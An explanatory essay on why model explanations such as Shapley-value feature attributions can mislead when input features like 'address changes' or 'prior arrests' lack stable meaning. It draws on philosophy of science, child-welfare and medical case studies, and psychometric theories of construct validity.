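# When Model Explanations Fail Because Input Features Lack Stable Meaning

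## What an explanation says about a model's inputs

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods that show people why a model gave a particular output. Most of these methods produce something like a list of the inputs the model used, such as income, age and late payments, with a number for how much each one counted. Engineers use these lists to debug models. Doctors and loan applicants can use them to judge whether to trust a prediction, or to work out what would have to change to get a different one.

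A list of this kind can get the arithmetic right and still mislead its reader, because an input's name does not guarantee that the input has one meaning. "Address changes" looks clear, but people change address for unrelated reasons. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters, and in particular about whether it limits explanation more than the better-known problem that many models are too complicated for anyone to follow. A model small enough to work through by hand can show what they disagree about.

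### From a person's life to a loan decision

Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. Creditworthiness is a *construct*, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, so the lender has to infer it from recorded information. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took the term from the quantitative social sciences, where socioeconomic status is a standard example. They argued that computer scientists tend to confuse constructs with whatever represents them in the data.

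An *operationalization* is the procedure that turns a construct into a recorded variable. For creditworthiness, lenders usually record whether each past borrower defaulted, or fell seriously behind, within a fixed period. That period is often one or two years, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Request for Information Regarding Use of Alternative Data and Modeling Techniques* (2017). The recorded outcome is the *label*, and the lender trains a model to predict it. This measure is fairly crude, because with a two-year period, a borrower who keeps up with payments for two years and goes bankrupt in the third is still labeled a good borrower.

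The variables that the model uses to make its prediction are its *features*. In a table of borrowers, each row is a person and each column is a feature. The lender in this invented example has only two columns, late payments and address changes, both over the past two years, and training has produced this formula:

$$\text{risk} = 5 + 3 \times \text{late payments} + 2 \times \text{address changes}$$

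The lender turns down anyone who scores above 15.

The second column resembles data that lenders have used or considered. The CFPB listed how often a person changes home, job, phone number or email address among such data, and noted that some consider these changes to be related to a consumer's "stability". The lender counts house moves only because it hopes that they go along with shaky finances, so the count is a *proxy*, a recorded variable that stands in for a construct or for another variable. A proxy can also stand in for something that the lender must not consider. In the CFPB's example, a subscription to a magazine about women's health would be strong evidence of the subscriber's sex. Regulators still worry about such proxies, and in November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, as the payments trade publication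 PYMNTS reported in *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Several steps separate a person's life from a lender's decision, and each can lose information. Consider three applicants. A man has been evicted twice for unpaid rent and has since moved again. A student has moved from a hall of residence to her parents' house and then to two rented rooms. A woman has left a violent partner and stayed with her sister, then in a refuge, then in a flat of her own. Their credit files show these moves only if they told their banks each time. If the woman had kept her post going to her sister's house, her file would show one move. An engineer then turns the record into a feature by counting every new address in 24 months, temporary or permanent, which gives all three people the value 3. The model multiplies this value by two, adds the other terms and compares the total with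 a cut-off. Nothing in the value distinguishes the man evicted for unpaid rent from the other two applicants.

The CFPB raised a similar real-world case. Members of the military may move often, which "may give a false impression of overall instability".

*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output. Neural networks with billions of parameters are very opaque, but the loan formula is a *readable model*, one whose whole rule a person can inspect and follow. None of this, then, comes from difficulty in following the model. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) calls a model interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decision process by considering the model alone. He also reserves the word "feature" for meaningful inputs, so a postal code or the number of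 cars counts as one and a pixel does not. Address changes would easily count too, but a person can understand that column's heading without knowing what a 3 in the column indicates about someone.

### How feature attribution works

A *feature attribution* explains one prediction by assigning each feature a number, which is its share of the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from interpretability and causal effects, which people often confuse with it. Interpretability is a property of the model, and a causal effect is what would happen to the prediction if somebody intervened to change a feature.

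One of the most popular ways to find those numbers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes how to apply it to models. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction for this person and the average prediction.

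In words, the procedure goes like this. Start with the average score, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. Learn the applicant's features one at a time, in some order, and note how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what one has already learned, so go through every possible order and take the average. That average is the feature's Shapley value. As a formula, for feature $j$ out of $M$ features:

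$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket on the right is the change in the expected score when $j$ is also known. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

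The shares always add up to the gap. A feature that never moves the expected score gets zero, and two features that add equally to every group get equal shares. The Shapley value is the only division that has these properties and also satisfies a rule about how shares combine when two games are added together. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ groups, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten features. Beyond that, people estimate the shares, often with SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

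For a linear model whose features are statistically independent of one another, the whole sum collapses into something that fits on one line:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$$

The share of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

Suppose an applicant has two late payments and three address changes, and the average is one of each. Her score is 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, and the average score is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. Late payments contribute 3 × (2 − 1) = +3 and address changes contribute 2 × (3 − 1) = +4, which add up to the gap of 7. The long formula gives the same result. If we learn about the late payments first, the expected score rises from 10 to 13 and then to 17, so late payments add 3 and address changes add 4. If we learn about the address changes first, it rises from 10 to 14 and then to 17, so each feature adds the same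 amount as before.

So address changes counted most, but that result depends on the point of comparison. If we instead use a person with no late payments and no moves, the two features contribute equally, at +6 each.

Correlation between features introduces another choice. Suppose that people who move a lot also tend to pay late, so that each move above the average comes with half an extra late payment, on average, and each late payment above the average comes with half an extra move. We would then expect someone who has moved three times to have paid late twice, so the expected score for someone known only to have moved three times is 17 instead of 14. The expected score for someone known only to have paid late twice is 14 instead of 13. Working through both orders again gives shares of +2 for late payments and +5 for address changes, even though the model and the applicant are the same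 as before.

The reason is that $v(S)$ has more than one reasonable definition. One can use the known features to guess the unknown ones, as in the last calculation, or fill in the unknown ones from the population at large. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the one-line formula needs independence only under the first definition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses a linear model to show that, under this first definition, a feature with a coefficient of zero, which the model never uses, can receive as much credit as the feature it is correlated with. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) concludes more generally that the uniqueness result still leaves many Shapley values to choose from. Sarpong and Commey go further and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

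This is a reason to state the assumptions, which here are that the features are independent and that the applicant is compared with the average. Once the lender has stated them, the +3 and +4 are exact and leave out no point of the score. They may also satisfy US rules, restated by the CFPB in 2024, under which the reasons for a refusal must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. "Late payments" and "address changes" accurately describe the factors in this formula. But neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell from the explanation whether an address change indicates unstable finances, student life or flight from violence.

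### Three questions that one explanation can blur

It helps to distinguish three questions: how the model computed the output, what the feature measures, and what either answer tells us about the world.

The +3 and +4 answer the question about computation for the loan formula, but an explanation of an opaque model can leave it open. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the rankings that different methods gave for the same prediction agreed only weakly, with a median rank correlation below 0.5. A correct explanation can also cover less of the model's behaviour than it seems to. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with a balance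 of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that being 34 by then will make no difference and that saving a little extra could not hurt. She may well be right if the model is simple, but if it is complicated, both assumptions can be false even though the bank's statement is true.

Finding out what a feature measures requires comparing the records with the circumstances of the people they describe, which examining the model cannot do. A feature has *stable meaning* when the same recorded value supports the same inference about the construct across people, places and times. The 3 in the address column does not have stable meaning if it covers both the evicted tenant and the student. Part of the problem may be poor *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same value. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from Universal Credit,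 the British benefits system, which totalled the wages a claimant received over a rolling one-month period. Someone earning £1,000 a month who was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. The payments and the total were correct, and an attribution would have accurately given high income as the reason for the decision. Reliability alone is not enough, since a perfect count of house moves could still be a poor guide to anybody's finances. A feature also needs *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a recorded value as a measure of a given construct.

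Even when the computation is clear and the feature measures what its name suggests, a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an attribution will then give age a share of the prediction. That share accurately describes the model, and age is a very well-defined feature, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the disease is related to age.

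An attribution also doesn't settle what the data as a whole show. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models of different types can make equivalent predictions and still have different feature attributions. The +4 for address changes is therefore a fact about this lender's formula. The lender would have to investigate separately whether people who move are worse borrowers, or would become better ones by staying put.

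A count of moves that mixes evictions with summer holidays might still predict default well enough across thousands of borrowers to be useful to the lender. But the lender would learn very little from it about why any particular applicant is a risk.

### What the dispute is about

Everyone in this debate accepts that the three questions differ, but they disagree about which one most limits what people can learn from an explanation, and about who should answer the other two. Some hold that unclear inputs limit explanation more than opacity does. They argue that people may still learn from a model nobody can follow if good evidence connects it to the phenomenon, and that a lack of such evidence, which the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, undermines even a model everybody can read. Researchers who start from measurement theory argue that a feature is a measurement like any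 other, so somebody has to validate it before people rely on its name in an explanation. Defenders of readable models reply that opacity is still the main limit, since people can hardly find a bad input, or judge the harm it does, until they can see how the model uses it. A more modest position is that an explanation need only describe the model, so the +3 and +4 are a complete success and the meaning of an address change is a question for whoever collected the data.

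## The case that unclear inputs limit explanation more than opacity

This case draws on Emily Sullivan's philosophical argument about how scientists learn from models, and on what engineers found confused social workers and doctors when they were shown explanations. Sullivan writes about the evidence behind a whole model, while the engineers write about individual input columns, so connecting the two takes some work.

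### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Philosophers of science have often held that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones, and that nobody can understand a phenomenon through a model without understanding the model. Sullivan disputes this in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), starting with factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. One program might compute it as 7 times the factorial of 6, and so on, multiplying only once it reaches 1. Another might keep a running product that goes 1, 2, 6, 24 and eventually 5,040. A climate scientist whose model needs factorials can ignore the difference, because both programs give the same answer and the difference has nothing to do with the climate. It would matter to someone asking about the program itself, such as an engineer who wanted to check the calculation halfway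 through.

Sullivan's main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. The coins stand for people of two races and the empty squares for vacant houses. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and the moves continue until no coin meets that condition. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when only 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

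Nobody can predict where a particular coin will go on either a wooden or a simulated board, but the model still shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a *how-possibly explanation*. A *how-actually explanation* of segregation in Chicago, for instance, would also need evidence that people there have such preferences and move because of them.

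When Schelling introduced his model, no evidence linked it to segregation in real cities, so it had a high degree of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Some evidence came in the early 1990s, though Sullivan describes it as limited. If that evidence had instead shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, even though anyone can follow its rules.

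### Three networks that nobody can follow

Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks, which she takes to be equally opaque. She thinks the network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy gives the most understanding. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, and they use that knowledge to decide whether to do a biopsy. A doctor can therefore use the network to help explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy. The training photographs mostly showed white skin, which Sullivan says limits the people this understanding covers.

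Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai built from the medical records of over 700,000 people, explains less. They tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, from severe diabetes to schizophrenia, and improved predictive accuracy by 15%. But it had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test did not distinguish the people who would develop it. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. A test in someone's record might reflect the patient's body or the doctor's suspicion. The results show that past records can predict disease, but not why people fall ill.

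A network that guesses sexual orientation from faces provides the least explanation. Its developers used photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, the network scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. The developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan also cites other evidence against the theory.

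The three cases are equally opaque but differ in how much understanding they provide, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty makes the difference. Jensen (2025) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that other writers commonly echo this view. The comparison does show that something other than opacity affects understanding. But because it holds opacity fixed, it can't show how much opacity matters. To find that out, one would want to compare two models with equally good evidence behind them, only one of which people could follow.

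Sullivan accepts that Schelling's model would explain nothing if all anyone knew about it was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. She argues that neural networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained the networks and can find out roughly what the networks respond to. For example, *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, can show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

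The melanoma case also complicates claims about unclear inputs, because that network's inputs are pixels, and a single pixel has no medical meaning. Doctors can still learn from the network because they know what a cancerous mole looks like as a whole. So link uncertainty is a broader idea than an unclear feature. A feature without stable meaning is one way the link can fail, and it matters most when the inputs are table columns that an explanation names one by one.

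Even a column with a clear meaning can need different evidence in different models. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, compares COMPAS, a commercial model of reoffending that US judges have used in sentencing and parole decisions, with an imagined model of cancer risk. In her example, both models use a person's postal code. She supposes that living in a certain area raises the chance of arrest because of how police work there, and raises the chance of cancer because the area is an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably cite the local cancer rate as a reason for extra screening, but a prisoner refused parole because of the local crime rate can object that other people's behaviour is irrelevant.

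### Discoveries made with opaque networks

Scientists have made discoveries using neural networks whose workings they could not follow. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains this with an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is true.

One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from a set of geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so there was probably a connection. They then measured which inputs most affected the network's accuracy, narrowed them to three, and used those to form a conjecture. The conjecture failed in some special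 cases, so they refined it into a theorem they could prove. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be equally valid if the conjecture had been a lucky guess.

The other example is predicting where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant, and none of the three was an input to the network.

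Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the output itself as the finding or base a high-stakes decision on it. A lender does this, since it acts on the score and no later proof makes the score unnecessary. Unlike lenders, the knot theorists also had inputs that each had an exact mathematical definition and took the same value for every equivalent version of a knot, so nobody had to ask what a given value meant.

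### What confused the child welfare screeners

Records about people are messier. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) drew on their work in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring to conclude that "models are only as interpretable as their features".

Their most detailed example is a tool for child welfare screeners in Colorado. When someone reports possible abuse, a team spends five to ten minutes deciding whether the agency should investigate. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child will have to leave home within two years. The tool uses a *lasso regression*, a linear formula like the lender's, except that training pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. According to *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier account of the same project,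 the model had 461 features, covering such things as the parents' ages, past referrals and court cases.

The researchers gave thirteen screeners a list of features with a SHAP value for each. The screeners worked through seven cases, with real descriptions and computer-generated data, and reported that the list helped in 91.8% of their analyses. But most of their confusion and distrust came from the features. Some were confusingly phrased, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as those about food aid, seemed unrelated to the risk. Some overlapped, because the model had the child's age in one column and a yes-or-no column for each age group, so an age group could contribute heavily to the prediction while age itself did not. One screener noticed that missing dates of birth for both parents greatly lowered the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective".

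This is good evidence that a fairly simple model can confuse the people who use it. It is weaker evidence that unclear features matter more than opacity, because nobody gave the same screeners an opaque model for comparison. The label was also unclear, not just the inputs. One team said that they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

Unclear features also limit explanations of opaque models. In much of the developing world, people work informally and governments have no reliable record of their income, so officials estimate it from proxies such as education and possessions. Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, chose an opaque model for these estimates because it was much more accurate than the readable ones they tried. They found that explanations in terms of its preprocessed inputs "would be useless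 for humans".

Researchers rarely define what makes a feature interpretable. In 19 leading conferences and journals, Zytek and colleagues found 106 papers since 2015 that mentioned both machine learning and "interpretable features", or an equivalent phrase. Of these, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those gave a concrete definition. Thirty of the 106 defined or measured interpretability in some way, but seven of those 30 meant only that people had chosen or designed the features, or that the features resembled ones people would choose. Only one paper had measured interpretability by testing it on users.

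### What better wording can repair

Zytek and colleagues replaced the single word "interpretable" with a list of properties that a feature may or may not have. These are the main ones for people who use a model to make decisions:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the user knows | "Mother is missing date of birth", not "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing that the user would choose | "Gender: male", not "gender is male: TRUE" |
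| Understandable | A real-world quantity that the user can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason for the user to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for the top speed of a car |
| Trackable | A clear route back to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the original trace |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recompute the value | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

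Engineers often make features less readable to suit the model. They turn a category such as gender into a set of yes-or-no columns (*one-hot encoding*), or replace an income with the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *Pyreal*, software that reverses these steps in the explanation. For one-hot columns, it adds up the columns' contributions and reports one total for the category.

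Rescaled numbers are even easier. Suppose that an engineer has replaced a value $x$ with $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If the coefficient of $z$ in a linear model is $\beta$, and the features are independent, the feature's share is

$$\beta\,(z - 0) = \frac{\beta}{\sigma}\,(x - \mu)$$

The right-hand side is the share the original value would have in an equivalent formula, so the share stays the same and only the displayed value has to change. In one *Pyreal* example, a median income of 1.23 becomes $34,231.

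Other transforms create new features. An engineer can group elevations into foothills and alpine zones instead of bands of equal width, add up referrals for different kinds of abuse, or flag missing values that software filled in.

*Pyreal* tested whether friendlier terms help by showing 94 people explanations in either those terms or the model's own. People with little experience of data or real estate rated the usefulness of the friendlier version at 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.40 for the model's terms. People with more experience of data, but none of real estate, preferred the model's terms, by 3.01 to 2.73. The friendlier version also made the model easier to criticise. The less experienced group criticised its logic in seven cases with the friendlier version, for example because income had too much influence, and in only one case with the model's terms. Some confusion remained.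 One person with real estate experience thought "number of households" meant the number living in a single home, but each row of the housing data described a whole block.

A better label would probably fix that misunderstanding, but better wording can't help when nobody has settled what a value refers to. "Mother is missing date of birth" is much clearer than "M_miss_DOB", but it is still unclear what a missing date indicates. The agency may never have dealt with the mother, or a clerk may have been in a hurry, and these would have different implications for the child. Somebody would have to find out how the agency fills in its records.

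The lender's count of address changes has every property in the table. People can read it, reason about it, trace it to the credit file and recompute it, and many would expect it to be related to default. But the evicted tenant, the student and the woman who left a violent partner can all have a count of 3. In this taxonomy, a feature is "meaningful" if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than construct validity.

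A pleasant-sounding feature name can also hide what the feature contains. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could fold race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", so that nobody could see what race contributed.

### Familiar medical names

Medical researchers have recently put a lot of effort into features that doctors recognise. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes judging models partly by whether their predictions rely on the features clinical experts would expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. This could catch some bad features, but it would also penalise a surprising feature that turned out to be right, and it could fail to flag a familiar one that two hospitals record differently.

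The clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) wanted to check the model's logic against the patient's history, and did not rely on abstract feature weights. They pointed out that a marker such as creatinine, which doctors use to assess the kidneys, might be irrelevant at first and critical during an acute flare-up. Even an exact laboratory value therefore has to be interpreted in context.

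*xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) shows how a familiar name can mislead. Hospitals record diagnoses using tens of thousands of codes, which the xMICD method condenses into at most a few hundred features, most of them named after groups of diseases. The method measures how similar each of a patient's codes is to a representative code for each group, then rescales the results for each code so that the most similar group gets 1 and the least similar gets 0. The patient's value for a group is the highest among their codes.

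Suppose a patient has one diagnosis, and its similarities to three disease groups are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. After rescaling, the patient's values are 0, 0.75 and 1. Similarities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 would have given the same values, so a patient can get a 1 for a disease group that their diagnosis barely resembles.

Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a high value does not necessarily mean that the patient has any disease in the group. In a version that used individual codes instead of groups, "do not resuscitate" was among the most influential features for predicting death in intensive care, but a patient could have a high value for it without any such order on record. The method predicted about as well as the unreadable representation it was built on, but a doctor who took the feature names literally would sometimes be wrong about the patient.

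### The argument as a whole

The best version of the argument combines Sullivan's view of evidence with the engineers' experience of features:

1. People usually want an explanation of a decision in order to learn about a person or the world, and not just about the model.
2. A model can help them to do this only to the extent that evidence connects what it relies on to what they want to know.
3. When a feature lacks stable meaning, this connection is weak, and making the model easier to follow does not strengthen it.
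4. People can usually find out enough about what an opaque model relies on to look for the missing evidence. *(This is the premise most open to attack.)*
5. So unclear inputs usually limit what people learn from an explanation more than opacity does.

Sullivan needs something like premise 4, because nobody can check the link between a feature and the world without knowing that the model uses the feature. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to two critics, she writes that "we generally know enough about the high-level decision points of a model", so the remaining problem lies outside it. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that understanding requires more knowledge of the model than this. Existing methods for getting that knowledge are also shaky, because the six attribution methods in Sarpong and Commey's example agreed only weakly with one another.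 Sullivan accepts, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), that when errors risk more harm, a model needs more transparency as well as better outside evidence. That would apply to many decisions about loans, parole and child welfare.

One of Sullivan's own examples is awkward for premise 4. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping that the others could recover at home. The network was very accurate, but a more readable model trained on the same data treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma did tend to survive, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Sending them home could have killed them. Sullivan counts this as a failure of the link, since surviving with treatment is poor evidence that someone would survive without it. She is right, and asthma is a fairly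 clear feature. But the researchers discovered the problem by reading a model they could follow, and then inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same thing.

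## The case that features are measurements and need validation

Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty leaves open what evidence would show that a single column, such as "prior arrests" in a model that predicts reoffending, measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have argued about a similar question since the 1920s because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. If their reasoning applies to machine learning, anyone who names a feature in an explanation is claiming that it measures something and should have evidence for that claim.

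### When the procedure is the meaning

One possible answer is that there is nothing to check, because a measurement just means whatever procedure produced it. The physicist Percy Bridgman came to this view partly through his work at Harvard, where he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Philosophers call this view *operationalism*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how it spread from physics to psychology.

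Bridgman's main example was length. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light's trip there and back. He thought these were, strictly speaking, two concepts. Physicists may use one name for both if the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both work, but he regarded the shared name as a convenience.

On this view, "prior arrests" means the number that a particular search of a particular database returns. This has some appeal as a rule for explanations, because people who read "three arrest entries in the state database since the age of 18" would probably not mistake it for a count of crimes.

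The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that if each measurement procedure defines its own concept, concepts would multiply without end. If one county logs a roadside citation as an arrest and the next does not, they would have two concepts of arrest, and a new search program would create a third. Bridgman answered that people should demonstrate that two procedures measure the same thing before assuming it. That is reasonable advice for anyone who merges records from several police forces.

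Donald Gillies raised the more damaging objection that if the procedure defines the concept, no measure can be wrong. If the search returns another man's arrests because the two men share a name, a strict operationalist cannot call the result a mistake as long as the program ran as specified. Bridgman later admitted that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and at a symposium in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein. Psychologists kept a milder version of operationalism, in which an operational definition is a provisional guide to where to look for something.

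### Networks and inferences

If a measure can be wrong, we need to say what would make it right. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed this problem after an American Psychological Association committee had worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. They pointed out that a psychologist who studies hunger usually means more by it than the hours since an animal last ate. Two animals that ate at the same time may have used very different amounts of energy since.

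Suppose, they wrote, that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but a psychologist who thinks the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would produce this pattern, but ambition probably would not.

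Cronbach and Meehl used the term *nomological network* for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and a measure of it is valid to the extent that it behaves as the network predicts. They wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then roughly 36% or more of that variation reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and further studies could narrow the range.

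They also warned against judging a measure by any one outcome. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but they now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. The warning applies to machine learning because engineers usually judge a feature by how well it predicts the label, and the label may be the worse measurement of the two.

To validate "prior arrests" as a measure of past offending, a researcher would first write down what else should be true if the measure is valid. People who admit to more offences in confidential surveys should have more arrests. If police double their patrols in one neighbourhood and offending there stays the same, the arrest count should not rise much. The researcher would also have to settle what "offending" covers. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open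 assault while the other includes hidden hostility, so the same evidence convinces one and makes the other doubtful. Two people could likewise disagree about arrest records if one has tax fraud in mind and the other street violence.

Later theorists paid more attention to how people use the scores. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise this tradition in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they design job tests that let candidates use a chatbot. Samuel Messick, who gave the view its standard form in 1989, held that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. He named two main threats to validity, which are that a measure can leave out part of the construct or depend on something outside it. An example of the second is a candidate who pastes the task into the chatbot and hands in the reply, so that the score measures the chatbot's ability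 instead of the candidate's.

Michael Kane turned Messick's idea into a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own support. For a defendant with three prior arrests, the first step would be scoring, which asks whether the count is right. One arrest might belong to someone else, or a clerk might have entered one incident twice. The second step is generalisation, which asks whether other years and other police forces' records would give a similar picture. The third is extrapolation from arrests to offending, and the last is the decision to keep the defendant in jail. Laying out the steps shows people where they disagree, since a defendant can accept that the police arrested him three times and still deny that he did anything.

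Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts as ways to judge tests of language models. He thinks that Messick and Kane spread validity over so many inferences that it is hard to say where it is established, and that they give little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. *The End of Construct Validity* raises another problem. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measurements of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, were valid until the theory was refuted, though it seems more natural to conclude that they never measured anything.

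### Must the attribute exist?

A third account is based on that conclusion. According to Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, sets out the argument at length. Whether a test is valid is a fact about the world, and validation is the work of finding out whether it is.

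He argues through examples that a strong correlation between two things does not make a measure of one a measure of the other. The loudness of thunder varies with the brightness of the lightning, since both depend on the size of the discharge and how far away it is, but a person who measures the thunder has not measured the lightning. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet bathroom scales do not measure height. He also thinks that psychology's networks are too loose to define anything. If intelligence is defined as whatever goes up with general knowledge and down with criminal behaviour, many things fit the definition.

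A feature has to measure what its name leads readers to think it measures. Supporters of validation can easily overstate this requirement by expecting a feature to measure the outcome it helps predict, which isn't necessary. A model that estimates people's heights may sensibly use their weight from bathroom scales, and an explanation that gives "weight" as a reason misleads nobody. "Prior arrests" is fine as a count of arrests, but it misleads a judge who reads it as a count of crimes.

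Borsboom's conditions allow "prior arrests" to count as a measure of offending because committing crimes causes arrests, even if police deployment has a larger effect on the count. By the same reasoning, it also counts as a measure of police attention. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures its attribute to other parts of psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, so a feature could be valid in his sense and still be too noisy to use. His conditions are stricter about constructs such as "criminality". If people have no lasting disposition of that kind, no column can measure it. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes *construct validity*, which concerns how a measure relates to a construct, from *construct legitimacy*, which concerns the construct itself, and thinks that much of the confusion in psychology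 comes from conflating the two.

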